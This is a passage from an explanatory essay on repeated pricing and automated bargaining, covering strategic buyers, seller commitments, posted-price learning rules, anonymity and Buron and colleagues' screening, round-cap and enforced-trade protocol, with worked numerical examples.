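Below the switch, the seller sets its prices for the naive buyers, starting high and cutting the price after a refusal. Sophisticated buyers refuse the first price to get the cut. One with a maximum of 75, for example, refuses 55.8 and pays 36.6 the next day. Above the switch, there are too many sophisticated buyers to ignore, so the seller starts low and raises the price for those who accept.

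Revenue is lowest at the switch and is below 45 for any sophisticated share between about 58 and 100 per cent. Replacing some sophisticated buyers with naive ones can reduce revenue, even though each naive buyer brings in more than a sophisticated one, because naive buyers make a bluff more believable. Just above the switch, about a fifth of refusals come from naive buyers whose maximum really is below 26.7, which tempts the seller to cut its price after a refusal. Sophisticated buyers expect the cut, so the seller has to lower its first price to get them to accept. After a refusal, it also has to randomise between 24.0 and 30.2, so that the price averages 26.7, the same as the first price, and the borderline buyer is indifferent.

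Patel and colleagues prove that this also happens when buyers' maximums aren't evenly spread. Under a standard condition on how revenue varies with price, there is always a range, where nearly all buyers already plan ahead, in which revenue rises as more of them do. If the seller can commit, revenue falls as more buyers plan ahead.

### Naive buyers in an endless relationship

Naive buyers help the seller over a long horizon. Patel and colleagues model a relationship with no fixed end, in which δ can also stand for the chance that the relationship survives to the next period. If all buyers are sophisticated and δ is at least one half, there is an equilibrium in which the seller always charges the lowest possible value. Buyers refuse anything higher because a buyer that accepted would face very high prices from then on. If the lowest value is zero, the seller gives its goods away. A few naive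 buyers rule out this zero-price outcome, since the seller could always post a positive price and sell to them.

In their example of what can happen instead, a buyer's maximum is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 20, δ is two thirds, and a tiny share of buyers are naive. The seller posts 2 in the first period. Sophisticated buyers with a maximum of 20 accept and then pay 10 in every later period. The other sophisticated buyers refuse and then pay 1 in every later period. Later periods together count twice as much as the first, so a buyer with a maximum of 20 gains 18 + 2 × 10 = 38 by accepting and 2 × 19 = 38 by refusing, which makes it just willing to reveal its maximum. A buyer with a maximum of 10 would gain 8 by accepting and 2 × 9 = 18 by refusing, so it refuses.

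The seller earns 8.67 in total, compared with 3 from always charging 1 and 20 from committing to the best fixed price. The seller learns that a buyer would pay 20 but still charges only 10, because sophisticated buyers refuse anything higher. This restraint makes the buyer willing to accept in the first place, and it results from the equilibrium without any promise by the seller.

Patel and colleagues also prove a general lower limit on revenue that doesn't depend on how rare naive buyers are. It applies to equilibria in which the seller never posts a price outside the range of maximums that a naive buyer might still have, and never earns less than it would by charging the bottom of that range for ever. They describe the result as approximating the revenue available with commitment, but the approximation is loose for patient parties. When almost all buyers are sophisticated and maximums are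 spread evenly from 0 to 100, the guaranteed total is 25δ, which is clearly better than zero but never exceeds the revenue from one ordinary day. The total with commitment is 25/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.9, the guaranteed total is 22.5, compared with 250 with commitment.

The same strategies remain an equilibrium when no buyers are naive. So when a relationship has no end, theory allows equilibria in which the seller learns nothing and others in which it learns a fair amount, and choosing between them depends on which seem reasonable. Immorlica and colleagues favoured the first kind by excluding prices that would make no sense in a single sale, such as asking 10 from a buyer known to value the good at 20. Patel and colleagues reply that a seller who suspects the buyer of being naive might have good reason to ask such a price. These findings don't contradict those of Hart and Tirole or Schmidt,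 which concern relationships with a known last period.

### How much the answers still reveal

The halving search treats every answer as honest, so it would misinterpret both a refusal and an acceptance in the fishmonger's two-day equilibrium. An honest refusal at 30 would leak 1.74 bits, but a refusal from a buyer who plans ahead leaks only 0.74, because any reserve price up to 60 remains possible. An acceptance from such a buyer leaks 1.32 bits, compared with 0.51 for an honest one, because only buyers with reserve prices above 60 accept. On average, the first answer leaks 0.97 bits, slightly more than the 0.88 from honest answers at the same price.

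So with only two sessions, planning ahead does little to reduce how much a buyer reveals in total. It does change which answer reveals the information, and to get that much information the seller has to open at 30 with sophisticated buyers instead of 57.1 with naive ones.

To interpret buyers' answers correctly, a seller needs to know how they choose between accepting and refusing, which depends on how they expect the seller to react. In the mixed population just above the switch, about 44 per cent of those who refuse 26.7 could have bought at a profit. A seller who took refusals at face value would put that share at zero. The seller can estimate from past sales how often buyers accept each price, but those rates no longer apply if it starts using the answers to set individual prices, because buyers who notice have a new reason to refuse.

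The leak shrinks when many sessions lie ahead. In the twelve-month example, buyers with a maximum of 40 and buyers with a maximum of 100 both accept a price of 40 for eleven months, so the seller learns nothing from their answers. In the twelfth month, the seller asks for 100 and only buyers with a maximum of 100 accept. The seller learns one bit from the answer but has no more sales in which to use it.

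## Promises that limit how a seller uses what it learns

A patient buyer refuses a good price because accepting it would bring higher prices later. A seller can weaken that motive by making a promise about its future prices. The seller still learns from every answer, but the promise restricts how it can use what it learns.

### Never raising the price after a purchase

Devanur and colleagues study a fishmonger who promises never to charge more than a price the buyer has already accepted, but may still charge less. Annual and two-year phone and internet contracts work much the same way.

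Over two days, the promise makes no difference to what anyone pays in total. Take the earlier two-day example again, with maximums spread evenly from 0 to 100, a first price p and an acceptance threshold t. A buyer at t that accepts pays p on both days and gains 2(t − p). If it refuses, it buys once, at t/2, and gains t/2. Setting these equal gives p = 0.75t, so the seller's average revenue is

(1 − t/100) × 1.5t + (t/200) × (t/2) = 1.5t − 0.0125t²

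This is the same formula as without the promise, so t is again 60 and revenue is again 45. Only the first price changes, from 30 to 45.

| Buyer's maximum | Pays without the promise | Pays with the promise | Total either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 30 to 60 | 30 on the second day | 30 on the second day | 30 |
| Above 60 | 30, then 60 | 45, then 45 | 90 |

Because the seller can no longer raise the price later, it adds that increase to the first price. The buyer's first answer still shows whether its reserve price is above or below 60, so it reveals as much as before.

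The promise matters more in a longer relationship. On a scale where the highest possible maximum is 1, Devanur and colleagues' formula for the revenue from n days simplifies to

Rₙ = Rₙ₋₁ + 1 / (4(1 + Rₙ₋₁)), with R₁ = 1/4

A seller committed to the best fixed price would earn another 1/4 every day, but with only the no-raise promise, each extra day adds less than the one before. Once R is large, an extra day adds about 1/(4R), so R² grows by about 1/2 per day and R grows roughly as √(n/2). For 100 days, this approximation gives 7.1 and the exact formula gives 6.2. The table uses the 0 to 100 scale again.

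| Days | First price | Buyers who accept it | Average revenue with the promise | With full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | Above 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 | Above 79 | 150 | 250 |
| 100 | 12.4 | Above 93 | 618 | 2,500 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | Above 98 | 2,140 | 25,000 |

Without any commitment, the seller's revenue would stay below a fixed sum no matter how many days there were. The promise improves on that because a buyer can accept a price without fear that the seller will then raise it. But the seller can still cut its price after a refusal, so buyers wait for the cut. On the first of 100 days, a buyer with a maximum of 80 would gain 6,765 by accepting 12.4 and paying that price every day. If it refuses, the price falls to 11.5 the next day, and the buyer gains 6,778 by buying at that price on the remaining 99 days. It can gain even more by waiting longer.

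Full commitment also rules out those cuts, so it earns the seller about four times as much over 100 days. Buyers have no reason to want full commitment, because they gain an average of only 1,250 when the seller can commit to 50 every day, compared with about 4,070 under the no-raise promise.

If the relationship has no fixed last day and is unlikely to end soon, a seller that makes the no-raise promise can earn almost any revenue from zero up to the full-commitment level. The seller does well in equilibria where it has a reputation for cutting its price very slowly and the buyer would respond to a faster cut by holding out for much lower prices. Devanur and colleagues also consider a seller that is forced, by something outside the model, to charge a constant share of the highest maximum the buyer might still have. This seller earns at least 69 per cent of the full-commitment revenue. Its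 first price is about 58.6, and if each day has a 1 per cent chance of being the last, it cuts the price by about 0.7 per cent after each refusal.

A buyer can check a no-raise promise against its own invoices and has a strong incentive to complain if the seller breaks it, so an ordinary contract may be enough. The seller could still add a delivery charge or replace the product with a more expensive one, and it can use what it has learned once the contract expires. A promise not to cut the price is much harder to enforce. Devanur and colleagues point out that both sides gain from a cut when the price is above the buyer's maximum, so neither would report it.

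### Announcing the whole pricing rule

A seller can go further and announce in advance exactly how each answer will affect later prices. Computer scientists judge such rules by their regret, which for a persistent reserve price is the revenue lost compared with charging the buyer's maximum every time:

Regret = T × v − total revenue

where T is the number of sales on offer and v the buyer's maximum. A rule is "no-regret" if its average loss per sale shrinks towards zero as T grows.

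Kleinberg and Leighton found the best possible rate for honest buyers in 2003. IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award* credits their paper with starting the study of learning from posted prices. Each buyer in their model wants only one copy of the good, so none can gain by refusing an acceptable price to bring down later ones. Under their rule, the seller starts at a price it knows the buyer will accept and raises it in small steps, because a price slightly too high loses the whole sale, while one slightly too low loses only the difference.

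If the maximum is 60, the seller tries 50, which the buyer accepts, and 75, which it refuses. The seller then climbs from 50 in steps of 6.25. The buyer accepts 56.25 and refuses 62.50. The seller then climbs from 56.25 in steps of 0.39, and the buyer accepts nine more prices, up to 59.77, before refusing 60.16. The seller has now located the maximum to within 0.4 and lost three sales. The step size, measured as a fraction of the full range, is squared after each refusal, so the number of refusals grows only as log log T. For a million sales, log₂ log₂ T is about 4.3, whereas halving can lead to about 20 refusals. Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no rule can achieve a slower rate of growth.

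A buyer that plans ahead can defeat this rule, and the seller's loss wouldn't show up in a more conventional measure of regret. That measure compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned, given the buyer's actual answers. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) describes a buyer that accepts only very low prices. A seller using a standard learning rule soon charges those prices and shows almost no regret, because the buyer refused everything higher. The paper therefore defines strategic regret, which measures the loss against what an honest buyer would have paid. It assumes that the real buyer knows the rule and responds in its own best interest.

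Their rule for a persistent reserve price starts at the top of the range and lowers the price by a small percentage after each refusal. Once the buyer accepts, the price stays fixed. Each time the buyer falsely refuses a price, it loses a purchase and gains only a small discount. For 10,000 sales, the recommended cut is about 1 per cent. The table shows how a buyer with a maximum of 60 would respond at different discount factors δ.

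| Buyer | Refusals before the first purchase | Price from then on | Seller's revenue as a share of the buyer's total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 52 | 59.6 | 99% |
| Plans ahead, δ = 0.9 | 60 | 55.0 | 91% |
| Plans ahead, δ = 1 | 509 | 0.6 | 1% |

The rule therefore works only if the buyer is less patient than the seller. Amin and colleagues argue that this assumption is realistic in online advertising, where an advertiser may want to reach people who have just viewed its product or to advertise a film before it opens. The assumption is less plausible for a manufacturer that needs the same part every month.

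No pricing rule removes this requirement. Let H be the buyer's horizon, the sum of the weights it gives to all the sales, which is close to 1/(1 − δ) in a long relationship. Amin and colleagues prove that under every rule, there is some maximum for which the seller's regret is at least the revenue from H/12 sales at the highest possible price. If the buyer doesn't discount, H equals T, so the seller loses a fixed share of the value of every sale. The proof treats the announced rule as a menu of purchases and payments that is the same for every buyer, because a buyer can imitate the answers of a buyer with any other maximum. A seller making a single sale must also offer every buyer the same menu, and no such menu takes nearly the full value from every type of buyer.

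A seller can have large regret even when it uses the best available rule. A seller that commits to a price of 50 every day earns 25 a day on average from buyers whose values average 50. Its regret grows in proportion to T, yet Devanur and colleagues show that no rule could earn more on average from buyers as patient as the seller. Learning raises revenue in these models because the buyer is less patient than the seller.

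### Making a refusal more expensive

For a fixed discount factor, the regret of Amin and colleagues' rule grows no faster than √T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) proves that regret grows at least this fast for any rule that only lowers its price until the buyer first accepts, even if the buyer is honest. Small cuts lose many sales before the buyer accepts, while large cuts may leave the price too low in every later sale. The two losses balance when each cut is about 1/√T of the price range.

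Their own rule uses Kleinberg and Leighton's prices but repeats each refused price until the buyer has refused it r times. A buyer that bluffs must now go without r purchases before it sees a lower price. If it still refuses, its maximum v can exceed the price p only by a limited amount:

v − p < δʳ × (L + δU) / ((1 − δ)(1 − δʳ))

Here L is the furthest the price could fall after the refusals, and U is the immediate rise after an acceptance. At a first price of 50, L is 50 and U is 25. With δ at 0.9, the formula rules out nothing after ten refusals. After 50 refusals it puts the maximum below 53.8, and after 75, below 50.3.

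The repetition also hurts the seller when the buyer is honest. A buyer with a maximum of 45 refuses a price of 50 all 50 times, and the seller loses 50 sales. That is tolerable on an advertising exchange, where, as Amin and colleagues note, one buyer may want thousands of slots a day. If the buyer purchases monthly, testing a single price would take over four years.

Drutsa (2017), in *Horizon-Independent Optimal Pricing in Repeated Auctions with Truthful and Strategic Buyers*, lowered the rate to log log T, the same as for honest buyers. His rule also repeats refused prices, but it can later return to a price the buyer has repeatedly refused and go above it, so a successful bluff needn't lower prices permanently. The seller doesn't need to know T in advance, which is useful when it can't tell how long the buyer will stay.

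A price that falls and then climbs past a level the buyer refused may confuse buyers. A second paper by Drutsa, *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017), gives a rule that has the same rate but never lowers the price.

| Rule | What discourages a false refusal | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and Leighton | Nothing, because buyers are honest | log log T |
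| Amin and colleagues | Each refusal brings only a small cut | H√T |
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | The seller repeats the refused price | H × log T × log log T |
| Drutsa | The seller repeats the refused price and may later exceed it | log log T, for a fixed δ |

All these rules assume that the buyer has one fixed maximum price. For a buyer whose value varies from sale to sale, Amin and colleagues propose working in phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, the seller first tries every price on a list many times, then charges the one that earned the most for the rest of the phase. The trials must last long enough that an impatient buyer would lose more by refusing prices below its value than it could gain from a lower price afterwards.

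The rules do not protect the buyer's secret, because they are designed to make an honest answer the buyer's best choice. If they succeed, the seller charges close to the buyer's maximum.

These promises also depend heavily on the seller keeping its word. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) treats announcing the algorithm as committing to it, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina say that sellers on advertising exchanges do disclose their algorithms in practice. If the algorithm involves no randomness and uses only the buyer's own answers, the buyer can calculate what the next price should be and will notice any departure from it.

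A buyer may notice that the seller has broken its promise and have no reason to object. Suppose a buyer has refused a price of 50 three times and the seller has promised to repeat that price 47 more times. If the seller believes the refusals, it would rather cut the price now than lose 47 sales, and the buyer would welcome the cut. But a buyer that expects the seller to give in has a reason to bluff. The buyer is therefore a poor enforcer of this promise. An exchange that runs the algorithm itself and gives the seller no way to override it would enforce the promise better.

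### One price for everybody

A seller with several buyers can promise to charge them all the same price, which limits how far it can act on one buyer's answers. Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2017) explain in *Repeated Sales with Multiple Strategic Buyers* that buyers then answer more freely, so the seller can learn from them.

This protection is stronger when there are more buyers. Suppose a seller with no costs and enough stock for everyone has learned that one buyer would pay 90, but knows only that each of the others has a maximum between 0 and 100. If the seller can set personal prices, it will charge the known buyer 90 instead of the usual 50. If it must charge everyone the same price and there are ten buyers in total, the most profitable price is 55.6, because raising it to 90 would lose too many of the other nine. With three buyers, the most profitable price is 75. With two, it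 is 90, so the known buyer gets no protection.

Without a common price, extra buyers may not help. In *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019), the seller can set a separate minimum price for each bidder. In each round, the seller chooses one bidder to deal with and sets the others' minimum prices too high for anyone to accept. The seller's regret against the highest bidder's maximum again grows no faster than log log T.

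Buyers can check that a seller charges everyone the same price by comparing what they paid, or a platform can display one price to everyone. A seller could still get around the promise with discounts, and Patel and colleagues mention coupons and special offers as less obvious forms of personal pricing. For example, a seller could post a price of 90 for everybody and privately send a coupon to each buyer it believes won't pay that much. To prevent this, an enforcer would have to see the final payments as well as the posted price.

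### Paying to be forgotten

Buyers can also keep a seller from using their past purchases by hiding who they are. *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, a working version of Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's 2012 article *Hide and seek*, adds this option to the two-day model. After buying on the first day, a buyer can pay a fee or go to some trouble to remove the record of the purchase. On the second day, the seller can't distinguish that buyer from someone who didn't buy. The table applies the paper's formulas to buyers' maximum prices spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no discounting.

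| Cost of hiding | Buyers who hide after a purchase | First-day price | Second-day price without a record | Second-day price with a record | Seller's revenue | Buyers' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | 50 | 50 | – | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 68% | 42.5 | 42.5 | 52.5 | 46.1 | 27.8 |
| 28.6 | None | 28.6 | 28.6 | 57.1 | 44.9 | 34.7 |
| 30 or more | None | 30 | 30 | 60 | 45 | 32.5 |

Free anonymity is best for the seller and worst for buyers as a group. Every buyer hides to avoid the price for known customers. But the buyers who hide have high maximums, so their presence among the unknown customers raises the price for everyone in that group. The seller earns 50, the same as any seller that can't recognise returning buyers.

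Buyers do best when hiding costs 28.6. Nobody hides at that cost, but the seller has to keep the gap between its two second-day prices small enough that known customers don't start. A seller that controls the cost of hiding will make hiding free, so a shop that offers anonymous checkout may be acting in its own interest, even though each customer who uses it is better off doing so.

Anonymity relies less on trust when buyers arrange it themselves, because a buyer that asks the seller to delete a record usually can't confirm that the seller has done so. The methods Conitzer and colleagues list are clearing browser cookies, using a temporary email address, paying with a gift card bought for cash and renting a postal box. A seller with few customers could still count its inventory to work out how many bought and then hid. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a third party could control the inventory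 to prevent this. A single industrial customer can hardly hide, because the seller knows where it sends the parts.

A buyer might also protect itself by choosing a bidding algorithm with an exploitative seller in mind. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) and *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?* (2026) both look for "strategically robust" bidding rules, which prevent a seller that exploits the rule's structure from earning more per auction, on average, than the most it could expect from a single sale. If the buyer's maximum is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, that limit is 25. The buyer needs no promise from the seller and has nothing to verify. But in the second paper the buyer's value is drawn at random again for every auction, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a buyer with a persistent reserve price.

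## Screening, round limits and enforced trades

Instead of relying on promises about future prices, designers can change the protocol so that bargainers reveal less and have less reason to pry. *Curiosity-Aware Bargaining* (Buron, Ductor and Guessoum, 2016) proposes three such changes to alternating offers. They are meant to address software agents that pretend to want a deal while they collect data for later negotiations. If these agents gain too large an advantage, ordinary bargainers may stop using the market.

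### Agents that bargain for information

An "uncurious" agent cares only about the price. A "curious" agent also values what it learns about the other side, and a "secretive" agent dislikes revealing anything about itself. When an agent is both curious and secretive, Buron and colleagues treat it at each step as whichever of the three types fits the balance between what it is learning and what it is revealing.

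In their simulation, a buyer with an initial reserve price R₀ that has made k proposals has a utility of

R₀ × Δ − p, if it buys at price p

R₀ × (Δ − 1), if there is no deal

where Δ adjusts for information. It is always 1 for an uncurious buyer. For a curious buyer it is logₙ(n + k), which starts at 1 and rises with every proposal, and for a secretive buyer it is 1 / logₙ(n + k), which falls. The constant n sets how much information matters, and a larger n gives it less weight.

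Buron and colleagues define the reserve price as the price at which utility is zero, R₀ × Δ, so in their model it changes during the session. "Break-even price" is a clearer name for it. The table shows this price for a buyer with a maximum of 120, with n set to 100 for illustration.

| Proposals made | Uncurious | Curious | Secretive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 20 | 120 | 124.8 | 115.4 |
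| 100 | 120 | 138.1 | 104.3 |
| Utility if talks fail after 100 | 0 | +18.1 | −15.7 |

A session that ends without a trade benefits a curious buyer and harms a secretive one. The simulated agents also use the break-even price to decide when to give up, so secretive agents quit early and curious ones may accept prices above 120.

Neither habit maximizes the buyer's utility under the formula. Buying at p instead of leaving changes any buyer's utility by R₀ − p, because the information has already been exchanged and Δ cancels out. After 100 proposals, a secretive buyer that can buy at 110 would end with a utility of −5.7 if it accepted and −15.7 if it left, but it leaves because 110 is above its break-even price. A curious buyer that pays 130 ends with 8.1, but would have had 18.1 if it had left. Some of the harm attributed to curiosity and secrecy in the simulation may therefore come from agents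 that treat past disclosures as a reason to accept or reject a price.

### The three rules

The first rule is screening. Before any offers, both sides tell a trusted third party their reserve prices, and the third party lets them bargain only if a zone of agreement exists. This prevents a secretive agent from revealing anything through offers to someone it could never have traded with.

Admission to the session still reveals some information. Suppose the seller's minimum is 80 and the buyer's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. The seller learns from the result of the screen whether the buyer's maximum is at least 80. This leaks 0.97 bits on average, the same as an honest answer to a posted price of 80. But the leak helps an honest seller little. If it could make only one offer, it would ask 140 whether or not it knew that the buyer had passed, since buyers with maximums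 below 80 would never have traded.

The second rule caps the number of exchanges, and the session fails if the two sides have not agreed within that limit. A cap usually favours whoever makes the last offer, so the third party collects a proposal from each side and passes both on at the same time.

Without that precaution, the advantage can be large. In Erdogan and colleagues' two-message sessions, only the starting side makes an offer. When both GPT-5.1 agents knew both limits, sellers that started took nearly all of the gain in completed deals, while sellers that responded took 0.4 per cent. With six messages, sellers that started took 74.5 per cent and those that responded took 32.6 per cent.

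A public cap on rounds can also help a learner work out the other side's reserve price. If the other side times its concessions to reach that price by the cap, the learner knows the deadline and can use it to infer the price from the concession curve. The learner sees fewer offers but can interpret each one more easily.

The third rule prevents either side from leaving without a trade. If one side rejects the deal or the session reaches the cap, the third party carries out a sale at the reserve prices they declared. With reserve prices of 120 and 80, the buyer pays 120, the seller receives 80, and the community of traders keeps the remaining 40 as a penalty. Neither side gains, whereas a deal at 100 would have given each 20.

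Under Buron and colleagues' own formula, this enforced trade is no worse for an honest buyer than an ordinary breakdown, though they describe it as the least favourable trade for both sides and a strong incentive to agree. Buying at R₀ gives a utility of R₀ × Δ − R₀, which equals R₀ × (Δ − 1), the utility of no deal. Only a buyer that has declared more than its true maximum is worse off under the rule than with no deal.

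An enforced trade can also reveal the secret the protocol is meant to protect. A seller that receives 80 and learns that the penalty was 40 can work out that the buyer declared 120. Buron and colleagues do not specify who sees these payments. To prevent the leak, the third party would have to hide each penalty, perhaps by publishing only the total from many sessions. Whoever keeps the penalties gains from failed talks, so letting that party set the cap would be unwise.

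### What the simulation found

Buron and colleagues ran 10,000 random draws in each setting. They drew reserve prices from a normal distribution and gave each agent a concession curve with random parameters. They tested screening alone, a cap of 500 messages alone, and all three rules together, but never enforced trades alone. They chose 500 because a lower cap sharply reduced the welfare of secretive agents and a higher one made no difference to them.

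| Agent | Screening alone | Cap alone | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurious, facing its own type | Welfare doubles | Falls by about 10% | Quadruples |
| Curious | Falls by about a sixth | Falls by 10% against uncurious agents, rises by 10% against secretive ones | Falls by about a sixth |
| Secretive | Turns from negative to positive, at about the same size | Loss shrinks by 9% | Positive, at about three times the size |

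The doubling for uncurious agents probably comes from averaging. Screening doesn't change how two such agents bargain once they meet, and a pair without a zone of agreement earns nothing either way. If buyers' and sellers' limits come from the same distribution, half of all random pairs have no zone of agreement. Leaving those pairs out would double the average without creating any extra trades. Secretive agents benefit more directly, because screening keeps them from revealing information in sessions that can't end in a trade.

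Curious agents lost no more under all three rules than under screening alone, so the cap and the enforced trades seem not to have deterred them further. The formula predicts this, since a curious agent gets the same payoff from an enforced trade at an honest limit as from a breakdown. However, if the averages cover only admitted pairs, curious agents also had fewer sessions to profit from, and their total loss was more than a sixth.

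Buron and colleagues attribute the quadrupling to faster concessions, as agents try to reach their limits before the cap. The agents follow a set formula, so the faster concessions were presumably an assumption of the simulation. The simulation doesn't test whether bargainers who choose their own strategies would respond to the rules this way.

The cap can help curious agents by making more sessions end in rejection, which leaves these agents with free information, and by stopping them from making bad deals late in a session. A secretive seller demands more as the session goes on, while a curious buyer's break-even price rises, so the two may settle at 130 when the buyer's maximum is 120. A cap that ended the session just before that deal would leave the buyer 10 better off. Curious agents would not need the cap to prevent such deals if they compared each price with what they would get by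 leaving.

### Whether the rules make honesty pay

Buron and colleagues prove two theorems about incentives. The first concerns a curious buyer that overstates its reserve price to get past the screen and talk to more sellers. Their proof considers three outcomes:

- The talks fail, and the buyer has to pay the inflated price that it declared.
- The two sides agree on a price above the buyer's true limit, so the buyer loses money.
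- They agree on a price below its true limit. An honest seller's minimum must then be below that limit too, so the screen would have admitted the pair anyway.

Overstating the true limit therefore never helps, but the theorem's "true limit" is the break-even price at the cap, which for a curious buyer includes the value of the information. The rules make such a buyer pay for information but don't stop it from getting it. With n at 100 and a cap that allows 100 proposals each, a buyer with a maximum of 120 has a break-even price of 138.1. It can declare 132, bargain with a seller whose minimum is 130, and let the talks fail. It then pays 12 more than the part is worth to it and gets information it values at 18.1.

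According to the second theorem, any agreement at a price between the two reserve prices is better for both sides than a rejection or reaching the cap. The proof assumes that agents prefer a better price when two sessions reveal the same amount of information. A session that runs to the cap reveals more than one that ends early, so the proof does not cover that comparison. A curious buyer that accepts 105 after one proposal has a utility of 15.3, while one that stalls through 100 proposals and then pays its honest limit of 120 has a utility of 18.1. It would do better still to stall and then agree at the last moment. The theorem therefore does not give a curious agent a reason to settle soon.

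Buron and colleagues acknowledge another loophole, that a buyer may declare a limit below its true one. Suppose a buyer's true maximum is 120, and the seller honestly declares a minimum that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. Suppose also that admitted pairs settle halfway between their declared limits.

| What the buyer does | Chance of a trade | Average price paid | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Average penalty |
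|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 120 and settles | 60% | 90 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Declares 80 and settles | 40% | 60 | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| Declares 120 and refuses everything | 60% | 120 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Declares 80 and refuses everything | 40% | 80 | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The buyer trades less often when it declares 80, but it pays much less and its average gain rises by a third. It never gets to bargain with sellers whose minimums are between 80 and 120, although both sides could have gained. The enforced trade protects this buyer, because the worst outcome after admission is paying 80 for an item it values at 120.

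A party can use the same trick to find good targets through the screen. A seller with a minimum of 80 that declares 140 bargains only with buyers that declare at least 140, and is sure of receiving at least 140 from each. By returning with different declarations, it can also search for one buyer's limit. A cryptographic screen would have the same problem. When buyers understate and sellers overstate, the screen rejects pairs that could have traded. For example, a buyer with a maximum of 120 that declares 90 never meets a seller with a minimum of 80 that declares 100.

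Buron and colleagues say their rules are effective assuming agents declare their true limits, but they leave open how to make understating unprofitable. They suggest looking at markets where one party negotiates with many others, because competition might help. In such a market, a buyer that understates its limit would risk losing the part to a rival.

### Counting messages instead of inferences

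No agent in the simulation runs an opponent model or estimates a reserve price. The formula assumes that information grows with the number of proposals, and it counts the buyer's own proposals even when the buyer is the one learning. It also assigns a value to that information directly, without simulating the later sessions in which an agent would use it. The study therefore measures how the rules affect the length and outcome of talks, but not how well an agent could infer a reserve price under them.

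The number of messages does not reliably indicate how much they reveal. Alice's three insurance offers were enough to estimate her budget to within about half a per cent, while a MiCRO agent can make a dozen bids and reveal only that its limit lies beyond the last one. A cap of 500 messages would hardly hinder a learner that needs only three or four offers. To limit inference from a concession curve, the cap would probably have to be below ten, and its effect on the number of deals matters much more at that level.

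The evidence on such tight caps is mixed. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiate a job offer covering issues such as salary and start date. With limits of five to nine turns, 98 to 100 per cent of sessions ended in agreement. In Erdogan and colleagues' price bargaining, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in only 70 per cent of four-message sessions, even though they knew one was possible, as they would after passing a screen. A job offer may be easier to agree on than a single price because some of its terms can suit both sides.

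The kind of limit also matters for language models. Sehgal and colleagues replaced the turn limit with a time limit of four, five or six minutes and deducted the time each message would take to speak. Only 4 per cent of sessions then ended in a deal, compared with 32 per cent when the agents learned the remaining time at every turn. A protocol for such agents should therefore limit the number of messages instead of the time, or at least tell the agents how much time remains.

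*Reaching Consensus Under a Deadline* (2019) summarises experiments in which most agreements came in the final seconds, and cites estimates that between a third and more than half of negotiations with a deadline may fail. It also cites work in which a moderate deadline improved the outcome. If bargainers settle only near the end, a learner should see fewer offers in a shorter session, but more sessions may fail unless the protocol enforces a trade.

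### Binding bargainers to trade

An enforced trade is less coercive than it sounds if both sides accept the rule before they start. A buyer that declares 120 agrees to buy at 120 or less, like an investor who places a limit order on a stock exchange. Enforced trades work best when the goods are standardised, the third party can hold the money, and members have agreed to the market's rules.

The rule is much harder to justify when circumstances can change during the talks. If the buyer declares 120 and then finds the same part elsewhere for 100, its true maximum falls to 100, but it must still pay 120 if the talks fail. A buyer that discovers a defect would have the same problem. Cautious buyers would therefore declare less than they are willing to pay, which makes the understating problem worse even among bargainers who do not want to manipulate the market.

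*BURON Cédric*, LIP6's summary of Buron's 2018 thesis at the Paris computer science laboratory, describes a closed marketplace for factoring, in which companies sell unpaid invoices at a discount to get cash immediately. The thesis proposes a protocol for this marketplace that gives agents an incentive to negotiate only when they really want to trade.

His later work fits the three rules poorly. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, present an agent for talks without a known deadline. Buron, Guessoum and colleagues (2022), in *MoCaNA, un agent de négociation automatique utilisant la recherche arborescente de Monte-Carlo*, apply it to factoring, where they consider it impossible to set a time limit. A financier's urgency changes with its spare cash and its other opportunities, and the talks may end abruptly when the customer pays the invoice. The 2022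 paper doesn't cite the three rules, and its agent models its opponents with Bayesian learning and other methods. Without a deadline, some sessions between this agent and a program called Nice Tit-for-Tat never ended.

The enforced-trade rule is also incomplete for factoring. The two sides negotiate the amount, the interest rate, the length of the financing and whose invoices to include, so neither has a single reserve price. A company might barely accept either a high rate for 30 days or a lower one for 60, and the third party would need another rule to choose which package to impose.

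Other designs let parties leave without trading. *Enabling Novel Interconnection Agreements with Path-Aware Networking Architectures* (2021) proposes a bargaining service called BOSCO for agreements between networks. Each party commits to one claim from a set that the service gives it. Every set includes an option to cancel, so no party has to accept an agreement that would leave it worse off. This protects parties whose circumstances have changed, but it also lets a party probe for information and then leave without penalty.

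A bargainer can also discourage stalling by leaving. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents that bargain for their users, the simulated counterpart leaves if, from the fifth turn on, the agent makes two proposals in a row that miss the counterpart's limit by more than 15 per cent of the scenario's price scale. This threat works against an agent that wants the deal, but a merely curious agent loses only the chance to see more offers. A buyer that knew the rule could also work out the seller's minimum from the bids that made the seller leave. On a scale of 100, for example, a seller with a minimum of 80 would stay after two bids of 66 but leave after two bids of 64.

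## Adding random noise to offers

A bargainer can also hide its reserve price without a third party or a new rule, by adding a random amount to each offer. A seller that fits a concession curve to a buyer's noisy bids then gets a less reliable estimate of the buyer's maximum. Researchers usually measure this kind of protection with differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about one person's data.

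### What differential privacy requires
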